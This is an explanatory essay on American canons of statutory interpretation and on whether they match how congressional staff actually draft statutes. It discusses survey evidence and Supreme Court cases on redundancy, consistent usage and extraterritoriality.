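# Defenses of interpretive canons that drafters do not follow

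## What interpretive canons are and what surveys of drafters found

Interpretive canons are standing presumptions that courts use to decide what unclear legal wording means. American judges have hundreds of them and rely on them in almost every case about the meaning of a statute. Some go back to English common law, while others are recent, such as the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first recognized by name in 2022. That doctrine requires a government agency to have clear statutory authority before it can regulate on a matter of great economic and political significance.

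Judges often defend canons by describing how legislatures write. Since 2002 a few legal scholars have checked those descriptions by interviewing the people who draft federal statutes, mostly committee staff and professional drafters rather than elected members. In the largest such study, a survey reported in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) found that drafters act on some canons without having heard of them, and that they know others but write in ways that contradict them. Courts still apply the canons that drafters disregard, and lawyers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

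### How a canon decides a case

Suppose a state legislature passes this short statute:

> A person who keeps hens, ducks, geese or other animals in a residential district without a permit commits an offense punishable by a fine of $500. Schools and farms are exempt.

Suppose a statute forbids owning hens, ducks, geese and "other animals", and an inspector fines a man who owns a greyhound. A dog is an animal, so on the widest reading the man has broken the law. His lawyer answers with *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), the canon under which a general term at the end of a list covers only things like the specific items before it. Since hens, ducks and geese are farmyard birds, the lawyer argues, "other animals" might cover turkeys or even goats, but not household pets. The lawyer can also cite the rule against superfluities, which is the presumption that no word in a statute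 is redundant. If "other animals" covered every animal, the legislature would have had no reason to mention hens.

Now a nursing home that keeps six hens for its residents asks for the exemption that schools have. It will probably lose. Under *expressio unius*, the canon that mentioning one thing implies excluding others, a list of two exceptions implies that there are no more.

The court heard no evidence about what the legislators thought of greyhounds or nursing homes, and probably none of them thought about either. The canons supplied a default reading, which applies unless the writer says otherwise. If the legislature had written "any animal, including household pets", the greyhound's owner would have had no argument.

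*Ejusdem generis*, the rule against superfluities and *expressio unius* are linguistic canons, which are presumptions about how people normally use words and sentences. Substantive canons favor a certain outcome or value. Suppose a woman in the same district keeps a pig in her kitchen as a pet. The pig is both a farm animal and a household pet, so the linguistic canons give no firm answer. Because the statute creates a criminal offense, the court may turn to a substantive canon, the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in favor of the accused and does not depend on how people use the word "animal".

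A definition quoted by MacPhee (2026) grades the force of substantive canons from weak to "super-strong". Clear statement rules are among the strongest. Under these rules, a statute has a certain effect only if its text says so plainly. For instance, a federal statute strips a state of its immunity from lawsuits only if Congress has made that intention unmistakably clear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a judge who applies such a rule may have to reject the reading she finds most plausible and adopt the second-best one.

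None of these presumptions is absolute, and some conflict with each other. Under the series-qualifier canon, a phrase that follows a list modifies every item in it. Under the rule of the last antecedent, the phrase modifies only the item next to it. The Congressional Research Service gives a Supreme Court example of each. In the first, a law defined automatic telephone dialers as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using" a number generator. The Court held that the equipment must use the generator whether it stores numbers or produces them. In the second, a law raised the sentence of anyone previously convicted of one of three sexual offenses, and the words "involving a minor" came after the third. The Court held that only the third offense had to involve a minor. Punctuation, structure and the similarity of the listed items help explain the difference, but a drafter cannot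 always predict which canon a court will apply.

### Why defenders of canons make claims about drafting

A judge who lets the greyhound's owner go has chosen one reading of the statute over another and needs some authority for doing so. American courts usually justify the choice by saying that the judge is the legislature's faithful agent, who carries out its decisions rather than her own.

Two rival schools claim that description. Textualists hold that courts should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would find in the enacted text. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia 2023) describes the version Justice Antonin Scalia championed, in which the judge uses standard rules of meaning and grammar to determine what an ordinary person would have understood the text to mean when it was enacted. Scalia argued that this method is necessary because the rule of law requires interpretive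 rules to be stable and to be applied predictably and neutrally. Purposivists read a statute in light of the policy behind it and are more willing to consult legislative history, which consists of the committee reports, debates and other records Congress produces while passing a statute.

Faithful agency makes facts about drafting matter, because an agent who reads instructions by a rule that the principal neither knows nor follows will sometimes do things the principal never asked for. Defenders of canons have therefore tended to add a factual claim. Some claim that a canon describes how Congress writes, so a court that applies it recovers what Congress meant. Others claim that Congress knows which canons the courts apply and writes with them in mind. Scalia made the second claim in a 2005 opinion, where he said that requirements of express wording may work as background canons of which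 Congress is "presumptively aware".

Textualists ask how a reasonable reader outside the legislature would understand a statute, and a few theorists argue along similar lines that courts are agents of the public. But Gluck and Bressman observe that even textualists who look for an objective meaning almost always pair it with a theory of legislative supremacy, the principle that the legislature's choices bind the courts. Substantive canons are harder for textualists to justify. MacPhee recounts the argument by the law professors Benjamin Eidelson and Matthew Stephenson that textualism is at its core a demand for faithful agency and that substantive canons are incompatible with it.

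Judges of every school concede that some of what the canons assume about how statutes are written is fiction. Many canons treat the whole U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, as the work of a single author, though nobody believes it is.

### Asking the drafters

Nourse and Schacter (2002), in *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, made the first real attempt to compare how courts picture legislative drafting with how it is done. They interviewed eighteen staff lawyers, sixteen from the Senate Judiciary Committee and two from the Senate's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan professionals write bills for whoever asks. The interviews were open-ended and started from the bill each lawyer had worked on most recently. These drafters were generally familiar with the courts' rules of interpretation but did not use them systematically. They put reaching agreement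 and getting something done ahead of the textual clarity that courts value. The sample is small, and the Judiciary Committee is hard to generalize from because nearly all its staff are lawyers with more drafting expertise than most congressional staff.

Gluck and Bressman wanted a broader sample and answers they could count. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they interviewed 137 congressional counsels, nearly all of them lawyers, using a survey of 171 questions. The respondents came from twenty-six committees and from the Offices of Legislative Counsel in both chambers. They were split almost evenly between the House and Senate, and the partisan staff were split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. About 70% of the interviews were in person and the rest were by telephone. Respondents could comment on any answer, and they made more than 4,000 comments. For most canons, the interviewers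 first described the concept in everyday words and only later asked about its legal name, so drafters who didn't know the Latin term could still show that they used the concept.

In Gluck and Bressman's survey of drafters, 71% of respondents said that the items in a statutory list "always" or "often" relate to one another. This is roughly the idea behind *ejusdem generis* and its close relative *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), under which a court reads an unclear word in a list by reference to the words around it. Yet 85% did not know *noscitur* by name and 65% did not know *ejusdem*. Gluck and Bressman acknowledge that their question was broader than the canons. A drafter could agree that hens, ducks and geese belong together and still want "or other animals" to cover every animal. They had tried a more exact version with sample statutory language, but their test audience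 complained that it felt like a law school exam.

The rule against superfluities showed the opposite pattern. It was one of the best-known canons, and 62% of respondents recognized it by name, but 18% said it rarely applies and another 45% said it only sometimes does. Several explained that drafters repeat themselves on purpose, to make sure they cover everything or to please a group that wants to see its own word in the bill.

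Courts also presume that a term keeps one meaning throughout a statute (the whole act rule) and throughout the U.S. Code (the whole code rule). Over 93% of respondents called consistency within a statute the goal, but only 9% said that drafters always or often intend terms to match across statutes on unrelated subjects. 74% thought that omnibus bills, which bundle many measures into one, are less likely to be internally consistent than bills on a single subject.

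More than half said that drafters never or rarely use dictionaries, and 15% said that they always or often do. The Supreme Court cited dictionaries in 225 opinions between 2000 and 2010, up from 16 in the 1960s. The respondents knew about the Court's use of dictionaries. "Scalia is a bright guy, but no one uses a freaking dictionary," one said, laughing.

In the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), Bressman and Gluck reported that drafters named several influences on a statute's wording, including the division of Congress into committees, the large role of nonpartisan professionals in writing the text, and the growing use of irregular procedures to pass bills. Staff also described their main conversation about a statute's meaning as one with the agencies that will carry it out, in which courts played little part.

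### Known or unknown, used or unused

Gluck and Bressman sorted the canons into four classes by whether drafters know that courts apply them and whether drafters write in line with them.

| | Drafters know the canon | Drafters do not know it as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafters write in line with it** | *Feedback canons:* the presumptions against displacing state law and against intruding on state functions | *Approximation canons:* *expressio unius*, *noscitur a sociis*, *ejusdem generis*, constitutional avoidance |
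| **Drafters do not write in line with it** | *Rejected canons:* the rule against superfluities, consistent usage, dictionaries | *Disconnected canons:* clear statement rules, perhaps lenity |

A feedback canon is one that drafters know and take into account. The examples in the table are two presumptions that protect the states. Courts hesitate to read an unclear federal statute as overriding state law (preemption) or as governing matters that states traditionally run. About 80% of respondents knew at least one of these presumptions by name, and 65% of those respondents said it played a role in their drafting. The authors also classify *Chevron* deference as a feedback canon. Under that doctrine, courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

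The feedback on state law was only partial, however. Respondents treated the presumptions as a reminder to think about the states and to be specific, not as a forecast of how courts would rule. Asked how courts would resolve an ambiguity about preemption, just 6% expected a ruling in favor of state law, the outcome the presumption usually supports. Twice as many expected the opposite, and 60% said that the presumptions did not necessarily favor either outcome.

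Approximation canons match how drafters write, even though drafters do not know them as legal rules. One example is constitutional avoidance, under which courts read an unclear statute so as not to raise a constitutional question. Only a quarter of the sixty-seven people asked about this canon had heard of it. But 69% of all respondents said that their expectations about constitutional rulings played a significant part in drafting, and some said it was their job to make sure a statute survives in court. This fits the canon's assumption that Congress tries to stay within the Constitution.

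*Expressio unius* fits the same category less well. Only about 33% said that naming some things always or often excludes the rest, and another 5% called exclusion the default. The authors counted the canon as an approximation because most of the other respondents said they signal an open list, usually with the word "including", and only 10% thought the presumption favored inclusion. The canon was also among the linguistic canons that respondents recognized best by name, though many seem not to have connected the Latin label with something they did every day.

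Rejected canons are those that drafters know and do not follow. "Rejected" is a strong word for the canon of consistent usage within a single statute, since nearly all respondents accepted consistency as an aim and blamed the committee system for the failures. The word fits dictionary use better, because drafters showed no sign of wishing they used dictionaries more. This difference matters to anyone who hopes that courts can change drafters' habits. A large majority of respondents said that greater consistency from courts would affect how they draft.

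Disconnected canons are unknown to drafters and do not match what they do. Clear statement rules are the most obvious example. Two-thirds of respondents said they were familiar with rules of this type, and about 30% said they could name one that mattered in drafting, but only six people, 4% of the sample, named a real one. Several others named *Chevron* or lenity, which are different kinds of canon. Lenity is marked "perhaps" in the table because the interviewers asked about it only by name. Most respondents who had worked on criminal bills did not recognize the name, but some may well have known the idea. To keep the interviews under an hour, Gluck and Bressman had cut the question that would have tested this.

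### Whose habits the survey measured

The respondents were volunteers, 137 out of roughly 650 counsels in Congress. They were somewhat older than a comparison group and had gone to higher-ranked law schools, though the data on both points were patchy. People interested in canons are more likely to volunteer an hour to discuss them. If this skewed the results, it probably made drafters look better informed than they are, so the findings that drafters didn't know certain canons are more reliable than the findings that they knew others. All the answers come from a single Congress, with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House, and they predate the Supreme Court's overruling of *Chevron* in 2024. Even so, both the majority and the dissent cited the survey in a 2026 case about investment funds, as Reason's *Justice Barrett v. Justice Jackson On Textualism* reported.

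A deeper objection is that Gluck and Bressman interviewed no elected members. They doubted that many would agree to take part, and members do not write statutory text anyway. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, asks why the understandings of staff should count when staff cannot enact laws. He imagines discovering that the committee that produced the final draft of the Constitution in 1787 had private rules of interpretation that conflicted with those lawyers used at the time. He suggests that hardly anyone would read the Constitution by the committee's rules without first asking whether the people who ratified it shared them.

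Manning sees a possible answer to his own objection. If members rely on staff to tell them what is in bills they do not read, the staff's understanding may reach them secondhand. But he doubts that one staffer's advice reliably conveys the habits of all the colleagues who wrote the other parts. His objection seems good when the question is what Congress as a body decided. It gives less help to a judge who defends a canon by saying that Congress writes that way. Staff do the writing, so if their habits are irrelevant, the judge's claim about how Congress writes is irrelevant too.

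### Prediction and convention

Gluck and Bressman argue that judges who use rejected or disconnected canons owe some reason other than a link to how Congress drafts, but they do not conclude that these canons are illegitimate. Such a reason is easiest to give for certain substantive canons, which judges can justify by the value each protects. Lenity serves fair notice, the principle that people should be able to learn what the law requires before anyone enforces it against them, and it can do so whether or not drafters have heard of it. A clear statement rule is harder to justify if drafters are unaware of it, because its purpose is to make Congress speak plainly on certain subjects, and Congress can hardly follow a rule it does not know about. The rule against superfluities and the whole code rule have no constitutional value of that kind to justify them.

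Two justifications for a canon are easily confused, and the survey bears on each differently. The predictive justification is that a canon is right because it usually matches what the writer meant. In the statute about hens, *ejusdem generis* would be justified on the ground that people who write "hens, ducks, geese or other animals" mostly have farmyard animals in mind. Interviews with drafters are direct evidence for or against such a claim. Even if the evidence supports a canon, a change in drafters' habits would remove this reason for applying it.

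The conventional justification for a canon is that writers and readers can rely on it once it is settled, whatever writers did before. If every court reads such lists narrowly, a legislature that wants to license dogs can add the word "dogs", and a dog owner's lawyer can tell him whether he needs a license without researching what the legislators had in mind. Manning defends linguistic canons in roughly this way. He points out that legislators give legal force to texts whose precise content they do not know, and that even obscure canons can serve them as "off-the-rack rules" for drawing lines, whether or not the drafters consciously used them in a given case.

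Gluck and Bressman agree that coordination, along with the wish to make the whole body of law cohere, is the best available explanation for the canons that drafters do not follow. But they doubt that courts are entitled to rely on it, because judges apply canons inconsistently and do not treat a choice of interpretive method as binding precedent. They add that anyone who mainly wanted to make the law predictable would choose a much shorter list of rules and rank them. Drafters also know the canons they reject and go on writing as before, which is not how people usually treat a convention they rely on. So for the canons in the bottom row of the table, the predictive justification is weak or missing, and the conventional one depends on facts about courts, drafters and the public that the survey only partly covered. Does a canon have to predict what drafters meant, or can a court justify it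 by how a settled rule helps the people who later write and read statutes?

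## Redundant words and repeated terms: rules defended as a discipline on drafting

The rule against superfluities and the presumption that a repeated term keeps one meaning have little support as predictions of how drafters write. Drafters know both canons and often write statutes that fit neither, but courts rely on them anyway. *The Belt-and-Suspenders Canon* (Leib and Brudney 2020) cites a count by John Golden, who found about 4,291 judicial uses of the rule against superfluities between 2000 and 2015, compared with 991 of *expressio unius* and 458 of *ejusdem generis*.

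Some defenders accept that the two canons poorly describe how drafters write statutes. They argue that courts should enforce the canons anyway, either because this improves later statutes or because courts have a duty to make the law coherent.

### How adding a word can exclude someone

One drafter told Gluck and Bressman in an interview about a bill that covered "medical service providers". The term already included hospitals, but stakeholders wanted to see them named, so staff added "hospitals".

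Suppose section 2 of the finished statute requires "medical service providers and hospitals" to report medicine shortages, and section 9 offers grants to "medical service providers" to pay for the reporting. When the hospitals asked to be named in section 2, nobody thought to change section 9. A hospital applies for a grant, the agency refuses, and the hospital sues.

The judge starts with section 2. If "medical service providers" already includes hospitals, the words "and hospitals" add nothing. She applies the rule against superfluities to avoid that reading, and concludes that a hospital is not a medical service provider. This does hospitals no harm under section 2, which names them separately. But she then presumes that "medical service providers" has the same meaning in section 9, so the hospital gets no grant.

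This result requires both canons, and Gluck and Bressman think many courts would reach it. They also think Congress probably wanted the opposite, since the word was there to assure hospitals that the statute included them.

A careful drafter could have prevented the problem with almost no effort. "Medical service providers, including hospitals" would have satisfied the stakeholders without implying that hospitals are not medical service providers. A definition at the start of the statute would also have worked, and drafters like definitions. Forty-six survey respondents brought them up without being asked. The best argument for punishing drafters who don't use these fixes is that they are easy.

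### Why drafters repeat themselves

Leib and Brudney give caution and consensus as the two main reasons for redundancy in statutes. A cautious drafter lists everything she can think of because she is afraid of leaving something out. In the survey, drafters spoke of wanting to "capture the universe". Consensus is the motive in the hospitals example. A senator, a constituent or a lobbyist wants to see a certain word, and drafters would rather add it than lose that person's support. Gluck and Bressman had expected some repetition in very long statutes, but their respondents described deliberate redundancy in short ones too, even within a single section.

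Senate procedure may add to the redundancy in statutes. Gluck and Bressman cite Victoria Nourse's argument that once the Senate has voted to end debate on a bill, the bill's supporters will put up with redundant amendments to keep it moving, because such votes are hard to win.

According to Leib and Brudney, legislatures sometimes repeat themselves to make sure that a new statute reverses a judicial reading they dislike, or that it leaves an older law alone. The rule against superfluities works against this precaution. A drafter adds a second phrase in case a judge reads the first too narrowly, but under the rule, the second phrase gives the judge a reason to read the first narrowly.

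American judges used to make more allowance for surplus words in statutes, under a canon called *ex abundanti cautela* ("from an abundance of caution"). Justice Joseph Story and Chief Justice John Marshall both used it in the early nineteenth century. Leib and Brudney would like courts to revive it under a plainer name, as a presumption that can compete with the rule against superfluities. They also quote Richard Posner, a federal judge, who pointed out in 1983 that judicial opinions and academic articles contain surplus words too, and asked whether judges and academics prepare them less carefully than legislatures prepare statutes.

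### The argument from discipline

In *Reading Law* (2012), Scalia and Garner reject the complaint that the rule against superfluities does not match political reality. In a passage that Gluck and Bressman quote, they reply that the rule is well known and that statutes ought to be drafted with care. They argue that if courts ignore "sloppily inserted words", this leads to "legislative free-riding and increasingly slipshod drafting", and that legislators who cannot spot useless words should hire "eagle-eyed editors". They defend the presumption of consistent usage on similar grounds, arguing that once lawyers know courts will give a repeated word one meaning, competent drafters will write accordingly.

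Congress can free-ride on the courts because editing a long bill takes time that it would rather spend on something else. If judges quietly repair the text in each case, Congress saves that time and litigants pay for the repairs. If judges refuse, they misread today's statute and some hospitals lose their grants, but the next committee writes "including hospitals" and future statutes are clearer for everybody who reads them.

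The rule is meant to change how drafters write, so evidence that they ignore it does not directly refute this argument. But it does suggest that the rule isn't having that effect. Gluck and Bressman conclude that courts cannot justify these canons as a way to teach drafters, because knowing the canons has not changed how drafters write.

One reason may be that the penalty falls on the wrong people. In the example, the hospital loses the money, not the drafter, who may have left Congress by the time a court decides the case. A hospital association has lobbyists who can ask for an amendment or insist on better wording next time, but other losing parties have no such help. Gluck and Bressman cite research showing that Congress rarely overrides courts, and the Supreme Court is especially reluctant to abandon its own earlier reading of a statute, so a misreading can last for decades.

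In *The New Textualism and Normative Canons*, his 2013 review of Scalia and Garner's book, Eskridge quotes with approval their defense of lenity. They argue that when a criminal law is unclear, the consequences should fall on the party better able to avoid and correct bad drafting, which is the Department of Justice or its state equivalent. The Department can usually get Congress to consider a bill if it loses a case that matters to it. By that standard, the rule against superfluities is a good discipline on drafting only in some cases, because it applies regardless of which party will lose.

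The discipline argument also assumes that drafters can do what courts ask, but often they can't keep usage consistent across a statute. Drafters described congressional committees as "islands". Committees write separate parts of a bill with little contact, and party leaders later combine the parts, perhaps with measures on other subjects. Staff on one committee have no control over another's vocabulary. Drafters already want consistency within a statute, so a stronger incentive would not remove this obstacle. Courts have shown little interest in how committees divide the work. Gluck and Bressman searched thirty years of Supreme Court opinions and found none that treated it as relevant to what a statute meant.

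Redundancy is easier to avoid because a committee lawyer can see the word "hospitals" going into the text and suggest a safer phrase. Gluck and Bressman imagine her explaining to a lobbyist that the extra word would do more harm than good in court. This might work, particularly since most drafters said they would write differently if courts were more predictable. But the lawyer still has to weigh a lawsuit that may never happen against a vote she needs this week. If the lobbyist insists on the exact wording, she will probably give in, and it is hard to call that careless.

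### Whether courts can tell why a word is there

Gluck and Bressman themselves raise a better reply to the evidence about lobbyists. Some words in a statute are instructions to courts and agencies, while others are there to please a group that wanted to be mentioned. A judge reading the text years later usually can't tell which is which. If she tried to find out, every case about a redundant word would turn into an inquiry into who had asked for it. Judges can apply a fixed rule that treats every word as an instruction, even though the rule may be a fiction.

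This is a good argument for having a fixed rule, but a weaker one for having this particular rule. Courts could just as easily presume that a specific word next to a general one is there for emphasis, and a judge could apply that rule without knowing anything about lobbyists either. Preferring the existing rule requires a further reason, such as that it improves drafting or that lawyers already know it.

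Sometimes the record does show what a list was for. Eskridge's example is *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). The Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal and defines "take" with a list of verbs that includes "harm", "hunt", "kill" and "capture". The government read "harm" to cover destroying an animal's habitat. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that reading for the majority, partly because "harm" would otherwise duplicate the other verbs. Eskridge suspects that staff simply overdid the list of things people can do to an animal. The bill's managers in the House and Senate had explained that this part of the Act was aimed at people who capture or kill animals, and that other parts protected habitat. He thinks their explanation should have outweighed the canon in reading the original 1973 text, although he agrees with the majority's result because of later amendments.

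Scalia's reading of the Act, in dissent, also had a superfluity problem. Congress had amended the Act in 1978 to exempt certain federal projects from the ban on taking animals, even if the projects threatened habitat. Eskridge points out that this exemption would be pointless if the ban did not cover habitat.

### Judges on both sides of the rule

These rules can discipline drafters only if courts apply them predictably, since a drafter cannot learn from a penalty that judges impose only now and then. The Supreme Court has often divided over redundancy, and the split among the justices varies from case to case.

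*Corley v. United States* (2009) was about a 1968 statute on confessions. One subsection made voluntary confessions admissible in federal court. Another provided that delay in bringing a suspect before a magistrate did not by itself make a voluntary confession inadmissible if it was made within six hours of arrest. Johnnie Corley had confessed to a bank robbery more than nine hours after his arrest. The government argued that only the first subsection mattered, because the confession was voluntary.

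Justice David Souter, writing for a five-justice majority, answered that the six-hour limit would have no effect under this reading. He called the rule against superfluities "one of the most basic interpretive canons". Justice Samuel Alito, for the four dissenters, thought Congress could sensibly have seen some practical value in the redundancy. Scalia joined the dissent three years before he and Garner published their defense of the rule.

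The majority seems to have had the better argument, because the six-hour limit entered the bill as a compromise after some senators objected to a version without one. People do not usually bargain over a time limit that they expect to have no effect. This reason does not depend on the rule disciplining drafters. The rule is better supported as a prediction when the alternative is to cancel a whole provision than when two nouns in a list overlap, as in the hospitals example. The loss also fell on the government, which is well placed to ask Congress for an amendment.

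Souter had taken the other side in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001). The Federal Arbitration Act exempts the employment contracts of "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" in interstate commerce. The majority held that the last phrase covered only transportation workers, since otherwise Congress would have had no reason to mention seamen and railroad employees. Souter replied in dissent that Congress had named them out of an abundance of caution. Under the ruling, the exemption did not cover the worker in the case, who sold electronics in a store and had sued his employer for discrimination.

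Scalia also moved between the two positions. Leib and Brudney quote *Reading Law* calling the belt-and-suspenders approach "ill-conceived but lamentably common". They also quote his 2015 dissent in *King v. Burwell*, where he said that lawmakers sometimes repeat themselves for emphasis or out of caution. In a passage from *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law professor Josh Blackman reproduced on his blog, Scalia had already limited the rule to cases where a competing reading would remove the redundancy. If the text is redundant on every reading, he wrote, the court should take it to mean what it says. This sensible limit makes the rule more a way of choosing between readings than a penalty for wordiness.

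The disagreement continued in the Supreme Court's *United States Postal Service v. Konan* (2026). As AP's *Supreme Court rules the Postal Service can’t be sued* (2026) reported, Lebene Konan, a Black landlord in Texas, alleged that postal employees deliberately withheld her mail for two years, partly because of racial prejudice. Federal law generally lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongdoing, except for claims arising out of the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail. Fox News reported that a district court dismissed the case under this exception and that an appeals court revived it, holding that the exception did not apply to intentional acts.

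If "loss" and "miscarriage" include mail that an employee deliberately fails to deliver, it is odd that Congress limited "transmission" to negligence. According to a Federalist Society summary, Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point for the four dissenters and took the limit as a sign that Congress meant to leave intentional misconduct outside the exception. Konan's side could also argue that such a broad reading of the first two words leaves "negligent transmission" with nothing to add.

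Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, accepted the overlap. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he reasoned that Congress routinely uses broad, overlapping terms to cover a wide range of cases, and that the ordinary meaning of the words overrides the canon. FBT Gibbons' *No Recourse for Intentional Nondelivery*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that he thought Congress had probably used overlapping terms to keep complaints about mail delivery out of court. This reasoning is similar to what drafters told Gluck and Bressman about covering everything. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the exception barred all of Konan's claims.

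Congress enacted the postal exception in 1946, so its drafters could not have learned anything from a ruling in 2026. The overlap hurt Konan, who lost because the Court excused it. If the dissent had won, the Postal Service would have borne the loss instead, and it could have asked Congress to change the law. Textualists also disagreed about the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who shares much of Thomas's approach to statutes, joined Sotomayor's dissent. A drafter reading these decisions would learn that redundancy is risky but could not tell when a court would hold it against her.

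### The argument from coherence

The other defense is that courts have a part in making the law coherent, whoever wrote its various pieces, and it does not depend on drafters learning anything. Gluck and Bressman trace this suggestion to Scalia, Justice Stephen Breyer and the law professor Elizabeth Garrett. In Scalia's version, courts are responsible for ensuring that the body of the law makes sense "within the permissible meanings of the text". Breyer wrote in a 2013 opinion that consistent interpretations of related state and federal laws make the law easier for both lawyers and other people to understand and follow.

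This defense suits consistent usage better than it suits the rule against superfluities. Someone who looks up a term in one section of a statute wants to rely on that meaning in the next, however many committees were involved. It is harder to see what the reader gains from a rule that every word must add something. In the hospitals example, the two canons tidy the wording but produce a strange policy, in which hospitals must file reports but cannot get the money offered to everyone else who files. A judge who wanted the program to make sense would give the hospital its grant.

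Gluck and Bressman point out that judges who relied on coherence would have to admit to what Garrett herself called "interpretive activism". A judge who gives a term one meaning throughout the U.S. Code, when drafters used it with several meanings, changes what some of those statutes do. Scalia and Garner promised that textualism would curb judges' tendency to read their own policy preferences into the law, but a preference for coherence is also a policy preference if Congress does not share it.

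The label does not show that the practice is wrong, since courts might have good reasons for making the law more uniform than Congress left it. But a judge who does this can no longer claim that she is only carrying out instructions, and she has to explain why uniform wording matters more than the grant Congress meant the hospital to have.

Comparisons between separate statutes are the hardest to defend in this way. Buzbee, in *The One-Congress Fiction in Statutory Interpretation* (2000), studied cases where the Supreme Court drew conclusions from differences in wording between laws passed by different Congresses. He argues that neither legislators nor litigants can predict which statutes a court will pick for comparison. The more statutes a judge can choose from, the more freedom she has to find one that supports the result she wants. Justice Felix Frankfurter made a related objection in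 1943, in a case where the Court compared seventeen statutes. He wrote that the differences between them might have meant something if one person had drafted all seventeen. Even Scalia and Garner are cautious about presuming consistency between unrelated statutes.

Eskridge objects to both defenses on democratic grounds. He argues that *Reading Law* includes canons that Congress "cannot follow when enacting complicated legislation", and that the rule against superfluities will often defeat legislative deals instead of enforcing them. He wants courts to abandon that rule and apply the related presumptions about a whole statute less rigidly. His evidence about drafters comes largely from the same survey, which he read before publication, so it does not independently confirm the survey's findings. "Cannot" also fits the presumption of consistent usage better than the rule against superfluities.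 Congress has no practical way to make every term match across a bill that several committees wrote, but it could leave out redundant words if it were willing to disappoint the people who asked for them.

Gluck and Bressman suggest a compromise for repeated terms. Courts could presume consistency only when a single committee wrote the statute, or only when it was not an omnibus bill. They think a court could check such facts fairly easily, but would find it much harder to learn why someone added a particular word. Courts would then ask for consistency where drafters can provide it, and the presumption would more often match what drafters meant. But a reader would have to know how a bill passed through Congress before she could tell whether a word in section 2 means the same thing in section 9.

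## Statutes silent about foreign conduct: canons as coordinating conventions

The justification based on convention treats a canon like a traffic rule, which works because drivers expect each other to follow it. The Supreme Court has made this argument for the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which a federal statute covers only conduct inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Many statutes don't specify where they apply. They provide that "whoever" does a certain thing commits an offense, or that "any person" who does it must pay damages. Read literally, these terms include people anywhere in the world.

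### An American employee in Saudi Arabia

A subsidiary of the Arabian American Oil Company hired Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, in Houston, and he later moved to Saudi Arabia to work for the parent company. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. He alleged that his supervisor had harassed him and that the company had dismissed him because of his race, religion and national origin.

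Title VII did not specify whether it protected Americans working abroad, but it exempted the employment of noncitizens outside the United States. Boureslan, the plaintiff, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, argued that nobody would write this exemption into a statute that applied only within the country. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), a majority of the Supreme Court found this inference too weak to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. As the Court's opinion in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010) later recounted, the majority thought Title VII was concerned with domestic employment. It also thought Congress would have addressed conflicts with foreign law if it had meant the act to apply abroad.

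Congress reversed the decision eight months later. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended Title VII to American citizens working abroad for American employers or for companies those employers control. It excused employers who would have to break local law to comply. The change did not apply to earlier conduct, so it did not help Boureslan.

Critics of the presumption can say that the Court misread the 1964 act and that Boureslan lost a claim Congress had meant him to have. They seem to be right about the act, because its exemption for noncitizens suggests that somebody had thought about foreign workplaces. Defenders can say that Congress saw the default and opted out of it, adding an exception for foreign law that a court could hardly have invented. They are right that the default was easy to change.

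The correction was easy partly because Congress was already working on a large civil rights bill. *Law as Equilibrium* (Eskridge and Frickey 1994) describes how the same act reversed two Supreme Court rulings on race discrimination at work. Congress will not have a bill like that under way for most statutes that a court misreads.

### Australian shares and a Florida fraud

The Court has applied a strong form of the presumption since 1991, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*. But lower courts had stopped applying it to securities fraud long before then. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Until 1967, trial judges in New York consistently held that it did not cover stock sales abroad. In 1968 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York,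 applied it to a sale of shares in Canada because the sale affected the price of shares traded in the United States. Four years later the court went further, in a case where fraudsters had induced an American company to buy securities in England. It concluded that Congress would have wanted the statute to apply "if Congress had thought about the point".

These rulings grew into the conduct-and-effects test. A court asked whether enough of the fraud had taken place in the United States or whether the fraud had a large enough effect there.

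The Supreme Court considered the test in *Morrison*. National Australia Bank had bought HomeSide, a mortgage-servicing company in Florida. In 2001 the bank reduced HomeSide's value in its accounts by a total of $2.2 billion, and its own share price fell. Australian investors sued in New York, alleging that HomeSide's executives had manipulated its financial models to make the business look more valuable. The alleged deception took place largely in Florida, but the investors had bought their shares outside the United States.

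All eight justices who took part ruled against the investors, and five of them abolished the test in an opinion by Scalia. He wrote that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does. He defended this presumption partly as a prediction, because Congress ordinarily legislates about domestic matters, and partly as a convention. He complained that decades of asking what Congress would have wanted had produced tests that were complicated and hard to predict. By applying the presumption in every case, the U.S. Supreme Court would preserve "a stable background against which Congress can legislate with predictable effects".

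This is an odd thing to say in an opinion that ended four decades of practice in the lower courts. A drafter who looked up the law in 2009 would have expected courts to use the conduct-and-effects test. If stability is the goal, the Court should have explained what happens to people who relied on the old default. The same problem arises with private suits and deference to agencies.

The presumption did not settle the case by itself, because the investors argued that they were only asking the Court to punish a fraud committed in Florida. Scalia replied that the statute's "focus" was on where people bought and sold securities, not on where someone had lied about them. A drafter who knows the presumption must therefore also predict what a court will decide the statute's focus is.

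### A provision that answered a different question

Less than a month after *Morrison*, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a long statute on financial regulation. Section 929P(b) gave federal courts "jurisdiction" over fraud cases brought by the government or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if someone took significant steps toward the fraud in the United States, or if conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. This was more or less the test that the Court had just abolished, though Congress did not restore it for private investors.

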